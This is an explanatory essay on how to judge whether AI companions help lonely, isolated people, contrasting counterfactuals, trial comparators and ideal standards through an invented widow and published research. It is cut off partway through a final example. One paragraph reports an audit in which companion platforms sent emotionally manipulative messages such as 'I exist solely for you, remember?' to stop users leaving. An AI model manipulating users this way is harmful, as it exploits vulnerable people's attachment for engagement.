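# Choosing the right counterfactual when evaluating AI companionship for isolated people

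## Counterfactuals, comparators and loneliness: the background

An AI companion is a chatbot, voice agent or robot that someone uses for company, emotional support or friendship. Whether one helps a lonely person depends at least as much on what that person would have had otherwise as on the product itself. People who disagree over AI companions often have different alternatives in mind.

In an invented example, a widow who lives alone scores 52 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale after three months with an AI companion. The scale is the most used loneliness questionnaire, and its scores run from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning more loneliness. At the same point, she would have scored 55 if she had gone on alone, 48 if a volunteer had phoned her every week, and 40 if a close friend had lived nearby.

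| What she would have had instead | Her score then | Her score with the companion | Effect of the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; she lives alone | 55 | 52 | a gain: 3 points less lonely |
| A weekly call from a volunteer | 48 | 52 | a loss: 4 points lonelier |
| A close friend nearby | 40 | 52 | a loss: 12 points lonelier |

Every row of this table describes the same widow and the same companion. Some writers compare AI companions with good human relationships, some with the isolation that users actually face, and some with the best help that somebody could have offered instead. Because they use different comparators, they could all accept every number in the table and still disagree.

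### The causal effect

The causal effect of the companion on the widow is her outcome with it minus her outcome under a named alternative:

effect = Y(companion) − Y(alternative)

Y is her score after three months, and lower scores are better. The effect is −3 compared with living alone, +4 compared with the volunteer and +12 compared with the friend. The effect of AI companions on loneliness therefore has no definite value until someone specifies the alternative.

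In a real case, nobody could observe the widow's loneliness score without the companion, because she lived through those three months only once, with it. Taking it away for the next three months would not recover the missing score. The anniversary of her husband's death may fall in that period, and by then she would be used to the companion and could miss it. Comparing her with a neighbour who never had a companion would not recover the score either, since the neighbour may have been less lonely to begin with, which may be why she never wanted one.

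Randomisation gets around this problem for groups, but not for the widow herself. *Causal Inference*, a textbook (Hernán and Robins, 2020), therefore treats individual and average causal effects separately. If we toss a coin for each of 200 widows much like her and give a companion to those who get heads, the two groups will start out alike on average, because the coin toss doesn't depend on how lonely, ill or talkative a woman is. The average score of the tails group then estimates what the heads group would have averaged without companions. If the heads group ends with an average of 52 and the tails group with 55, the estimated average effect is −3.

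Chance still leaves a wide margin around that estimate, because loneliness scores vary a lot between people. *The Effect of Loneliness on Social Networking Sites Use* gives a mean of 40.39 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10.8 among university students in Shiraz. With that spread and 100 women in each group, the 95% margin is about 3 points either way, so a measured gain of 3 is compatible with a true gain of anywhere from 0 to 6. Many studies are far smaller. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, reviewed 17 studies of conversational agents for older people, and the median intervention group had 18 members. Two groups of 18 would give a margin of about 7 points at the same spread.

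An average effect can also hide differences between people. An effect of −3 could mean that the companion lowered every widow's score by 3 points, or that it lowered the score by 10 for half of them and raised it by 4 for the other half. The trial also estimates the effect only relative to whatever the comparison group received. If those women received nothing, the trial can't show how a companion compares with a volunteer's call.

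### Counterfactual, comparator and standard

Public argument runs together three things that the widow's case keeps apart.

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the AI companion. For the widow, that is probably another three months alone and a score of 55. The counterfactual depends on her family, her town and who is deciding. A charity deciding whether to give her a companion might otherwise have a volunteer phone her, in which case the counterfactual score for its decision is 48.

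The comparator is what the other group in a study actually gets or does. Researchers choose it, and they have to consider more than an isolated person's situation. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions*, a guide to trials in chronic pain, lists scientific, clinical, practical, budgetary and ethical grounds for the choice. The comparator may therefore not match the counterfactual. For example, a careful trial of a companion against a word-puzzle app yields a sound estimate of the difference between them, but that difference matters to very few people because hardly anyone's alternative to a companion is a word-puzzle app.

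A standard is a picture of a good relationship that people use to judge how good something is, whether or not the person could have such a relationship. The close friend nearby is usually a standard. If the widow has no such friend and no prospect of one, the 12 points measure how far her life falls short of a better one, and the companion did not cause the shortfall. The 12 points become harm if the companion keeps her from a friend she would otherwise have made. This would be displacement, in which time or effort spent with an AI companion replaces contact with people. The friend would then be part of the counterfactual, but it takes evidence to establish whether displacement happens.

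Users themselves reason from both counterfactuals and standards. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, includes written answers from people who use AI for social or emotional purposes. One respondent, who relied on AI for social needs, wrote, "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions". Another granted that talking to AI had something in common with friendship but objected that "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." Both can be right, because the first was describing a counterfactual and the second was applying a standard.

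This confusion also affects opinion polls. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Yam (2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. Because "help or hurt" doesn't specify the alternative to using a chatbot, a respondent who pictures a teenager dropping her friends and one who pictures a housebound man with no visitors could agree about both cases and still give opposite answers.

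### AI companions and the people who use them

Some AI companions are apps built for companionship, such as Replika and Character.AI. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes people using Character.AI to talk with fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors, therapists and personas they create themselves. Other AI companions are general assistants, like ChatGPT, that people use for company. Robots and voice assistants make up most of the rest, and they dominate the research on older people. Of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed, nine used robots, four used voice assistants and only one used a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Most of that research therefore concerns machines that are much worse at conversation than the AI people now have on their phones.

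How many people use AI companions depends heavily on the definition. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classed 27% of US adult internet users as AI companion users in May 2026. They counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Of these users, 20% (about one in twenty adult internet users) had turned to AI because they felt lonely, and the share was 29% among the least sociable and 15% among the most sociable. General assistants were far more common than dedicated apps, with 83% having used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. In Britain, 31% of regular language-model users seek personal and emotional support from the models, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

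Few of these people resemble the widow. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel with her boyfriend while on her way to dinner with friends counts as a companion user in the American survey. Without ChatGPT, she may well have asked those friends instead.

### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the distressing feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Social isolation is having few relationships or little contact with others, which an outside observer can measure. A person can have either without the other. A retired man who sees his daughter once a month and likes it that way is isolated but may not be lonely. A woman with a husband, three children and a busy office can be lonely every day.

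Researchers measure isolation by counting a person's social ties. The short form of the Lubben Social Network Scale, for instance, has six questions about how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, could call on for help, and could talk to about private matters. Scores run from 0 to 30, and researchers usually take a score below 12 as a sign of isolation.

Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to ask people about it. The UCLA scale has 20 questions, which people answer from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often"). *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* gives the example "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Nine of the questions are worded the opposite way, so someone who is not lonely would answer "often". Researchers reverse the scores for those nine, then add up all 20.

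Answers to that sample question are hard to interpret when the respondent uses an AI companion. A woman who counts her chatbot as company may answer "rarely", while another who lives the same life but doesn't count it may answer "often". A researcher can't tell from either answer whether the woman has stopped phoning her sister. An AI companion could lower a person's loneliness and deepen her isolation in the same three months, and a researcher who measured only loneliness would record an improvement. Research on older people has this problem. Of the 17 studies in the review by Satake and colleagues, 12 measured loneliness and none used a validated measure of social isolation.

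There is also no agreed score at which loneliness begins. *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms*, a study of older adults in Mexico City, would class the widow's 52 as "moderately high". *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults*, a study of people receiving care at home, treats any score above 43 as high. *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students* counts any score below 60 as normal, so by its standard the widow is not lonely with the companion or in any of the counterfactuals. A claim that a product "moved users out of loneliness" therefore means little without the cut-off, and differences in points are safer to compare.

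Measuring in points has its own problem, because scores drift. The Mexico City study cites a correlation of 0.73 between scores that the same people gave two months apart. Together with a spread like that of the Shiraz students, this implies that one person's score ordinarily moves by about 8 points over two months without any intervention. The widow's 3-point gain would therefore be impossible to detect from her own questionnaires, and only data from a group could show it.

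### Control groups and effect sizes

The simplest study has no comparison group. Researchers give people a companion and report the pre-post change, which is the difference between the group's scores before and after. Suppose the widow scored 58 on the day the companion arrived and 52 at follow-up. Her pre-post change is a fall of 6 points, but she would have fallen to 55 without the companion, so it caused only half of the improvement. Such drops are common because studies recruit people while they are lonely, often at an unusually bad moment, and bad moments tend to pass. With a correlation of 0.73 between scores two months apart and a general average of about 40, people recruited at 58 would average about 53 two months later without any help.

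A control group takes care of this, since its members drift too. What else it takes care of depends on what its members get.

A waitlist control is a group that researchers promise the intervention later and give nothing in the meantime. Widows like this one would average 55 on a waitlist, so the companion would show a gain of 3. But the promise may distort the comparison, because a woman who expects help in three months may put off looking for any and then score worse than she would have in ordinary life.

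Usual care means people keep whatever service or routine they already have. The widow has none, so her figure is again 55. In a town where volunteers already phone half of the widows, the usual-care average would be 51.5, and companions that replaced those calls would show a loss of half a point. So "usual care" can mean quite different things in two trials of the same product.

An active control group does another activity that involves similar time and attention. Suppose widows who spend the same half-hour a day with an audiobook app average 53. Then 2 points of the 3-point difference came from having something to do and a research team that took an interest, and 1 point came from the companionship itself. Drug trials equalize attention with a placebo, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who has the real medicine. This is hard to do in a companion trial because a participant will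 almost certainly know she is talking to a chatbot.

Researchers have argued for years about how to choose comparators. According to the *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health*, the disagreement was serious enough for the US National Institutes of Health to form an expert panel on the subject. The problem is worse for reviews that pool many trials, because those trials may have used different comparators. *Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions* cites early research in which comparators varied substantially between behavioural trials and changed the size of the effect. It adds that reviewers do not commonly allow for this and that trial reports often describe the comparator poorly.

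To pool trials that used different questionnaires, reviewers convert each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. Dividing the widow's 3 points by the Shiraz standard deviation of 10.8 gives 0.28. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Among the loneliest quarter of the Shiraz students, the standard deviation was only 5.86, because people selected for being lonely differ less in how lonely they are. Dividing the same 3 points by 5.86 gives 0.51. The same improvement can therefore count as a medium effect in a trial that admits only lonely people and a small one in a trial open to everyone.

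Reviewers can also standardise a pre-post change, and the result looks like a standardised mean difference. Satake and colleagues planned to compare intervention groups with control groups, but too few studies allowed it, so they standardised the change within each intervention group instead. For a group of widows whose mean score fell from 58 to 52, that method gives about 0.56 if the divisor is again 10.8. Comparing the widows with a waitlist group whose mean score fell from 58 to 55 over the same months gives 0.28.

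## The case for measuring against good human relationships

Some critics would object to the widow's companion whether it lowered her loneliness by 3 points or by 20. They think she needs somebody to care about her, and that a machine can't, however well it talks. The best known of them is Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has spent decades studying people's attachments to machines. In an interview with Laine Perfas, *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?* (2026), she said "there is nobody there who cares about you" and that a chatbot doesn't care whether its user gets up from a good conversation to cook pasta or to commit suicide.

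Pope Leo XIV made a similar point in his May 2026 encyclical on AI, writing that AI systems do not "know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean" (quoted in Global Sisters Report). The Catholic priest Michael Baggot writes in *AI Companions* that these products simulate relationships without reciprocity. In a scholarly article, he traces the objection to the Catholic teaching that people are relational by nature and find fulfilment through healthy connections with God and their neighbours. The view doesn't depend on religion, though. The philosopher Evan Arnet (2025) grants that a companion may offer a steady hand or a kind word, but argues that it cannot provide the mutual caring that people expect from the truest friendships.

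### What chatbots lack

Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, used more than 50 years of relationship research to examine how far chatbots fulfil the functions of a close relationship. A person and a chatbot can influence each other and talk often, about many things, over a long period. Users can find the replies supportive, feel connected and grow as a result.

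Smith and colleagues write that chatbots make only superficial requests of their users, so users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one. For example, a friend might ask the widow for a lift to the hospital on a morning when she had planned to stay in bed. She would go reluctantly and the friend would owe her a favour, whereas her AI companion will never need a lift. Smith and colleagues add that chatbots may reinforce undesirable behaviour.

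Chatbots also lack shared experience with the people they talk to. In a 2023 speech reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), Turkle pointed out that chatbots have no bodies, have not lived a human life and do not fear illness or death. A chatbot can describe a widow's first Christmas alone well, but it can't draw on having lived through one, as another widow can.

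De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists reciprocity among the features of AI companions. Much of the disagreement with Smith and colleagues is over what the word means. De Freitas calls something reciprocal if it can respond to what a person does, as chatbots plainly can. Smith and colleagues are concerned with what the other party asks of you, and chatbots offer very little reciprocity in that sense.

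But companies can make a companion act as if it needs its user. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative messages, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?", when people tried to leave. These messages kept people engaged for longer. A widow may feel needed when she stays up another hour for a companion that seems hurt, but she loses sleep without helping anyone.

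Some evidence suggests that people provide something that chatbots don't. In a trial that De Freitas describes, texting a randomly assigned student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did.

### The argument from deception

The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow go further. They argue that even the comfort people get from a machine does them no real good. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, were writing about robots for older people, but most of their argument applies equally to chatbots. It runs as follows:

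1. Robots can at best imitate friendship, love and concern.
2. If a woman feels that a robot cares about her, and benefits from that feeling, she does so because she is mistaken about the robot.
3. Most people want others to love them. They don't merely want to believe that others love them.
4. The mistaken belief therefore doesn't give her what she wants, however happy it makes her.
5. Anyone who gives her the robot in order to produce this belief is deceiving her, and so fails to respect her as a person.

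To support the first step, they point out that sometimes the only fitting response to another person's suffering is to acknowledge that we share the same frailties, as when a friend's pain moves us to tears. A machine that can't fall ill or die has no such frailties to acknowledge. They concede that if robots ever became capable of real love and friendship, substituting them for people would presumably not be wrong.

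The third step rests on the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give you a convincing illusion of a much better life. The Sparrows argue that most people would refuse to trade their real lives for it, because they want the world to be a certain way and not just to experience it as being that way. The Sparrows also think that we have a duty to see the world accurately, although they call failing to do so a minor moral fault. They say that it is better for people to be happy than sad, other things being equal, but that other things are rarely equal when the happiness depends on a mistake.

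The second step is the weakest. People who use ChatGPT or Replika generally know that they are talking to software, and many seem to benefit anyway. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* describes an experiment that varied both who wrote the replies and whom participants believed they were talking to. Telling participants that their partner was an AI reduced the closeness they felt but did not prevent it. So people can bond with an AI without mistaking it for a human, though that mistake may strengthen the bond.

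The Sparrows anticipated part of this. They count unconscious reactions to a robot's behaviour as delusions too, so a user could know the facts and still be responding to an illusion. This stretches the idea of deception a long way. A man who cries at a film is reacting to something that never happened, but he has no false beliefs about the actors and nobody has wronged him.

They also predicted that people who saw a robot for what it was would get little lasting benefit from it, comparing the pleasure to having an interesting view from the window. They added, in 2006, that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. AI has since made that remark outdated. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology.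 These users had chosen to keep using Replika, and feeling close to something does not prove that it does you good. But the grief they expected suggests that comparing a companion to a view understates how attached people can become.

The argument is strongest for people with severe dementia, who may be unable to tell a robot from a carer, and much weaker for a widow who knows she is talking to a machine.

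### Turkle on expecting less of each other

Turkle worries mainly about what happens to people's other relationships. "We have come to expect more from technology and less from each other," she said in the 2023 speech. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, she describes how this happens. People first call a robot pet better than nothing, because a grandmother is allergic to dogs. Soon they call it simply better, because it will never die.

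At that point, as Turkle told Hayes (2026) in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, we "judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver" instead of judging the chatbot by what a friend would do. A chatbot is always available and never has a bad day, so human friends start to look like hard work. Turkle expects the effect to be worst for the young. In a passage from her 2026 book, quoted by Cooperman (2026) in *Artificial Intimacy*, she warns that children who grow up with such a companion "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity". According to Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), Pope Leo similarly wrote that people who talk to AI might lose the desire to seek out other people at all.

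Interviews with young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions support part of this. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), some participants did judge people against their chatbots, but they came to expect more of people. One said that the bots "really do listen to you and comfort you", and that this had changed what they looked for in a date. That could be a healthy lesson for someone used to partners who don't listen. Others worried that their expectations had become unrealistic, and some felt less need for a human partner. The interviews can't show how common each reaction is, or whether those who lost interest in dating would have lost it anyway. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, leave it to further research whether chatbots reduce socialising by offering the benefits of a relationship without the effort.

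### Low bars and adaptive preferences

The best reason to compare AI companionship with good human relationships is that almost anything looks good compared with misery. A radio may well help someone who would otherwise be alone in an empty flat, and so may sedatives. If a companion product only has to be better than being alone, manufacturers have little reason to improve it further, and governments need not do anything more for isolated people.

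Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, imagines a nursing home where robots wash, feed and move the residents, and companion robots chat with them all day. The residents laugh a lot and seem happy. The visitor who describes the scene is the first outsider to enter the building in five years. Sparrow grants that these residents may be happier than they would be in a present-day home with overworked and sometimes rude staff, but he still thinks we should try to avoid such a future.

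Sparrow argues that happiness is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going, since a morphine drip could keep a person in continuous ecstasy and nobody would call that good care. Asking whether people are getting what they want is not enough either, because people in bad situations tend to lower their hopes to fit. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences, an idea Sparrow takes from the social theorist Jon Elster. Someone who has gone without visitors for years may stop wanting them, and then be satisfied with very little.

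This is a problem for research on loneliness, because loneliness depends on what people want as well as what they have. Suppose the widow wants five good conversations a week and has one, a shortfall of four. If after two years she wants only two, her shortfall has dropped to one, though she still has one conversation a week. Her score on a loneliness questionnaire could improve without anything in her life getting better. An AI companion could produce the same result by teaching her to expect less of people.

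Sparrow's solution is to judge lives partly by a list of things that are good for people whether or not they ask for them. The list includes recognition and respect, which he thinks only human relationships can provide. Recognition means that others acknowledge you as a particular person and a valued member of a community. Respect means that your aims count as much as anyone else's. He admits that any such list is controversial. Using one also allows outsiders to tell a contented woman that her life is going badly, and they could be wrong, because some people who say they like living alone really do.

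Researchers could give people a real alternative and see whether they take it. The Sparrows proposed something close to this in 2006. They wanted a representative group of older people to question roboticists and their critics at length, then vote on whether they would prefer robots to plausible alternatives, such as more expensive human care or fewer hours of it. The Sparrows thought the group would be highly unlikely to endorse most of the proposed uses of robots, although they acknowledged that older people in at least one robot study had been enthusiastic.

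### When the better option is unavailable

Measuring a companion against good human relationships doesn't show what would happen if somebody took it away. Suppose the widow has no close friend and no prospect of one, so her only choice is between the companion (a loneliness score of 52) and living alone without it (55). With the companion, she is 12 points lonelier than she would be with a close friend nearby (40). If her daughter removes it for that reason, the gap will grow to 15 points.

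Raising the standard doesn't change this. Compared with an ideal life in which she would score 30, she falls short by 22 points with the companion and by 25 without it. The difference is still 3 points, because the standard cancels out:

(companion − standard) − (alone − standard) = companion − alone

Someone who favors measuring AI companionship against good human relationships could argue that a loneliness score leaves out most of what matters, such as recognition and shared experience. But an isolated person without an AI companion lacks those too, so their absence from AI companionship isn't a reason to prefer being alone.

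Two of the critics' arguments still hold despite this objection, because they concern effects of the companion itself. If the Sparrows are right that it deceives her, she would avoid that harm by living without it. And if Turkle is right that companions make people less willing to put up with each other, the companion may be part of the reason no friend appears.

Suppose the widow would have a 30% chance of making a close friend without the companion, and no chance with it. Her expected score without it is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 40 = 50.5, which is better than the 52 she would have with it. At a 20% chance the two options are equal, and below that she is better off with the companion. If the companion has no effect on her chances, and a friend would bring her to 40 either way, she is better off with it unless the friendship is certain. So the case against the companion depends on how likely she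 is to make a friend and how much the companion reduces that likelihood. Both are facts about the widow and the companion that we can't derive from an account of what good friendship is.

Baggot partly agrees. He accepts that a chatbot can seem better than nothing to people without human support and might nudge some of them out of despair, but he wants the comfort to be temporary and to lead back to people. He also warns against idealising human relationships, since people betray and manipulate each other and not all human contact satisfies the need for connection.

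### Availability as a social choice

Defenders of the standard can reasonably reply that somebody decided what support would be available. The widow may have no visitors because her council closed the day centre. In the interview with Laine Perfas, Turkle complained that society is defunding therapy, social support and social work while pouring resources into data centres, and that people then cite the staff shortage as a reason to use chatbots. For the same reason, the Sparrows refused to ask older people whether they would prefer robot carers to no carers, because they thought the question misrepresented the choice.

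Sparrow's later paper adds that the choice between a robot and going without may become real if enough people treat it as real. If rich countries invest in robots instead of better wages for care workers, older people may one day face that choice. Most would sensibly take the robot, and because people adapt, most would probably be content with it. He thinks their contentment would not justify the neglect that left them with no other option. The prediction depends on robots replacing staff, which the Sparrows expect because care homes are under pressure to cut costs.

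The strength of the reply depends on who is choosing. A health minister can't argue that human company is unavailable when she helps decide whether to fund it. The widow's daughter can't reopen the day centre, and if she withholds the companion to protest the cuts, her mother will suffer for it. She can buy the companion and campaign for the day centre without contradicting herself.

The minister can't provide a close friend, however much she spends. But she can pay for places and people that make friendship more likely. Baggot's list includes parks, libraries, parishes, and more trained nurses and chaplains. She could also fund weekly calls from a volunteer. In the invented example, these calls would help the widow less than a close friend would, but more than the AI companion.

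## The case for measuring against the isolation people actually face

The widow's daughter can campaign for the day centre, but it won't reopen this month, and her mother will spend most of the month alone. Defenders of AI companions usually have somebody like her in mind. They argue that a companion is better than nothing:

1. Some people have nobody to keep them company.
2. Human company will not reach them soon.
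3. An AI companion would make them less lonely.
4. So anyone who withholds the companion harms them.

The argument doesn't rely on any standard of good friendship, so a critic has to deny a premise or show that the companion does other harm that outweighs the relief. The Sparrows tried the second with their argument from deception.

The conclusion is a little too strong. Taking an AI companion away from a woman who relies on it harms her in the ordinary sense. Never buying her one is more like failing to help, and whether that is wrong depends on whether anyone owed her help.

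### Jecker and Bloom

Jecker (2021), in *Sociable Robots for Later Life*, argues that dignity may require society to make reasonable efforts to give some older people access to sociable robots. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, writes that respecting people's dignity requires reasonable efforts to keep them above a minimum level of ten central human capabilities. These include health, play, emotions and affiliation, which means being able to live for and in relation to others. Sociable robots could one day be part of those efforts. She has in mind older people, including socially isolated ones, who have no other way of reaching the minimum.

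Jecker's main example of an isolated person is Li Wei, an 81-year-old in Hong Kong whose wife died seven years ago. His daughter is his main visitor, but she has come less often since she had a second child, who is disabled and needs intensive support. Most of his old friends rarely go out or have moved into care homes, and he is too introverted to make new ones easily. She imagines a "friendbot" that would play cards with him, coax him out for a walk and hum his favourite songs slightly off key to make him laugh.

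Jecker's claim that people like Li Wei have no alternative contains the "better than nothing" argument. But she is arguing for a duty to provide robots, so she needs to show that a robot does more than relieve loneliness. Feeling less lonely may be good for Li Wei's health, but to restore his capability for affiliation, the robot has to count as one of the "others" he lives in relation to, which Turkle denies. Jecker replies that we already value relationships in which one side gives little or nothing back, such as a child's with a pet rat or a carer's with an unconscious patient. These examples suggest that Li Wei could care for a robot, but not that it could care for him.

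Jecker also replies that it doesn't much matter whether the robot is a true friend, or what goes on inside it, as long as the relationship adds value to Li Wei's life. This reply is easier to defend, because it depends only on whether he would be better off.

She also answers the Sparrows' fear of care homes without human staff. She argues that ageing societies will not have enough working-age adults to provide care, and that bringing in low-paid carers from poorer countries has led to exploitation and leaves those countries short of carers. This supports the second premise more for washing and lifting than for company, because a retired neighbour of 75 can play cards with Li Wei but can't safely lift him out of the bath.

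The second premise was most plausible during the COVID-19 pandemic. When Jecker (2020) first proposed robot friends for isolated older people in *You've got a friend in me*, many care homes had barred all visitors. Even residents with loving children ten minutes away might not see them at all, though some could talk to them by phone.

The psychologist Paul Bloom (2025) defends the same premise for ordinary times in his New Yorker essay *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*. He writes that rich people can always pay for company, but there isn't enough money or manpower to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener day after day. He accepts the critics' point that people often need a person, and sometimes a hug, but notes that not everyone has those options. He quotes a Reddit user who opened ChatGPT in tears "because I had no one to talk to about it."

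Bloom's conclusion is narrower than Jecker's. He thinks AI companions should be available to those who need them most, especially older people and people with cognitive impairments who can do nothing about their loneliness. For them, he writes, "offering comfort is simply humane," and the problem in his title concerns everyone else.

### Who the argument fits

Engelhart (2021), in *What Robots Can—and Can’t—Do for the Old and Lonely*, describes Virginia Kellner, a real person of the kind Jecker and Bloom have in mind. Kellner got a robot cat around her 92nd birthday and kept it near her in what Engelhart calls a "big empty house". Others likely to fit are people who can't leave home, people whose partner has died, and disabled people who live alone.

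In France, the charity Petits Frères des Pauvres (2026) estimates that 750,000 people over 60, about 4% of that age group, have no or almost no contacts. The group grew from 300,000 in 2017 to 530,000 in 2021, according to a press kit from the charity (2026). The charity also estimates that about 9 million people over 60 don't go out every day. Its earlier summary, *Les 10 chiffres clés de l’isolement* (2025), adds that about 1.5 million older people never or almost never see their close family, and that another 3.2 million have no children or grandchildren.

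In England, the charity Age UK estimates that 270,000 people aged 65 or over, about 3%, go a week without speaking to a friend or family member. Re-engage's *Why the national loneliness picture doesn’t tell the full story* reports that around 500,000 people aged 60 or over see and speak to nobody on five or six days a week. Both figures are small shares of older people, and they don't conflict because they use different ages and different definitions of contact.

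Not all of these people are lonely, however. Age UK reports that people who go a week without such contact are almost three times as likely to be lonely, but that only 7% of people over 65 in the UK are often lonely. If the threefold ratio also holds for being often lonely, roughly one in five of the people without weekly contact are often lonely.

Most lonely people don't lack contact, either. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a British study of about 4,500 people who were either socially isolated or lonely. Only about 9% were both, and most were lonely without any obvious lack of social connection. The first premise is about isolated people and the third is about lonely people, so the argument as written applies only to that 9%. The others might still benefit from a companion, but that would take a different argument.

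Disability shows a similar pattern. *Loneliness trajectories surrounding mobility loss* covers 12,306 older adults, about a third of whom developed difficulty getting around. On a loneliness scale from 0 to 6, this group averaged 1.08 when the difficulty began, compared with 0.58 for those who stayed mobile. People whose difficulty lasted averaged 1.21. They were also older and more likely to live alone, so immobility may explain only part of the gap. An average of 1.21 is still low, so it will often be wrong to assume that a woman with a walking frame is desperate for company.

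### What isolated people do otherwise

Even isolated people almost always have some alternative to an AI companion. *Home Alone* (Adena, Hamermesh and colleagues, 2023) used diaries in which women over 70 in four countries recorded what they did during a day and who was with them. In the United States, Poland and France, widows spent 37 or 38 percentage points more of their time alone than comparable married women, and 14 to 17 points more with people other than a husband. So of every ten hours that a married woman spends with her husband, a comparable widow spends about seven alone and three with other people.

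Much of the time goes to television. Women in the American sample, married and widowed combined, watched an average of 4.2 hours a day, compared with 3.1 in Poland and Britain and 2.7 in France. American widows watched about three hours a week more than comparable married women, while the differences in the other countries were smaller and less certain. If the widow starts talking to an AI companion for half an hour each evening, most of that time will probably come from television. The companion then has to be better for her than the programs it replaces, such as a quiz show she has watched for twenty years with presenters she feels she knows.

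For some people, the alternative to an AI companion includes regular human contact. Audrey, a bereaved woman who spoke to Age UK, has talked to a volunteer called Andrew every Thursday morning for almost three years, and calls it "the highlight of my week." Crédoc, a French research centre, interviewed people who were isolated or living alone and found that small exchanges with neighbours gave structure to their daily lives, though these were often very brief and seldom grew into close relationships. A paid carer can matter more than either, and Jecker notes that many migrant carers become something like family to the people they look after.

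People can keep all of this contact when they start using an AI companion. In an interview reported in *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (Desai, 2026), the neuroscientist Allison Sekuler recommends AI to people living alone as a "supplement" to human company, not a replacement. If Audrey keeps her Thursday call and talks to a companion on the other six days, the fair comparison is with how she would otherwise have spent those days. If she gives up the call, the comparison must also include her conversations with Andrew.

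A companion device can also put people in touch with other people. Bennett describes Richard, a man in his sixties with mild cognitive impairment who lived alone and received an Amazon Echo, a voice assistant, as part of a study. He used it to video-call his niece, whom he hadn't seen in a very long time. The lead researcher recalled that his face lit up. Over three months, loneliness fell slightly among the study's participants, and it fell more among those whose device had a screen. That pattern would make sense if some of the benefit came from seeing relatives. If so, a simple video phone might have helped Richard as much as the Echo did.

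The "better than nothing" argument can still hold despite these alternatives, but only if the companion helps beyond what they already do. The hypothetical widow's score of 55 without a companion already reflects her television, her radio and the neighbour who waves. A researcher who compares her with similar women leading their ordinary lives accounts for these. Somebody who pictures an empty, silent room instead will guess a counterfactual score well above 55 and credit the companion with relief that the radio was already providing.

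### How long loneliness lasts

The second premise also makes a claim about the future, that company won't come *soon*. *Chronic loneliness and isolation phenotypes and physical and mental health* (Ma, Bone and colleagues, 2026) used data on 4,090 older people in England, surveyed twice, two years apart. 442 people were lonely both times, roughly 250 only the first time, and a similar number only the second. So nearly two-thirds of the people who were lonely at the start were also lonely two years later.

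Loneliness in later life often lasts, so telling a lonely person to wait is frequently bad advice. But if a company reported that a third of its lonely older users were no longer lonely after two years, that would be about what happens without its product. The total number of lonely people would not show this turnover, because almost as many people became lonely as stopped being lonely.

Two surveys can't show what happened between them, and some of the 442 may have recovered and relapsed. The sample also averaged 67 years old, and 71% were married. Loneliness may well last longer among 85-year-olds who live alone, because its causes are harder to reverse. Re-engage makes this point about people over 75, whose loneliness tends to follow from bereavement, failing health and shrinking social circles, whereas younger people's is more often tied to a passing stage of life.

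Bereavement shows how much timing matters. *Social Isolation, Social Support, and Loneliness Profiles Before and After Spousal Death* (Freak-Poli, Kung and colleagues, 2022) followed 749 Australians who were between 55 and 85 when their partner died. The table gives the change in the share who agreed that they often felt very lonely, compared with more than two years before the death.

| Time since the death | Women | Men |
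|---|---|---|
| First year | +18.8 points | +31.0 points |
| Second year | +13.5 points | +37.3 points |
| Third year and after | +9.8 points | +15.8 points |

About half of the increase had gone by the third year, for men and women alike. Among men, only those with higher incomes returned to their earlier level after the second year. Suanet and van Tilburg (2020), in *Is Loneliness After Widowhood Less Prevalent in Recent Times Than Decades Ago?*, studied 700 widowed people in the Netherlands. Loneliness rose more steeply among those widowed young or in more recent years, but they also recovered better.

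Recovery is often incomplete, though. Adena and colleagues found that three years after the death, widows had regained only half of their lost life satisfaction if it followed a long illness, and 36% if it was sudden.

Suppose two women both score 58 on the UCLA scale today. Ann's husband died in the spring. Without an AI companion, her grief would ease somewhat, and in two years she would score 48. Joan has lived alone for ten years, and without one she would score 57 in two years. Both get the same companion, and two years later both score 52.

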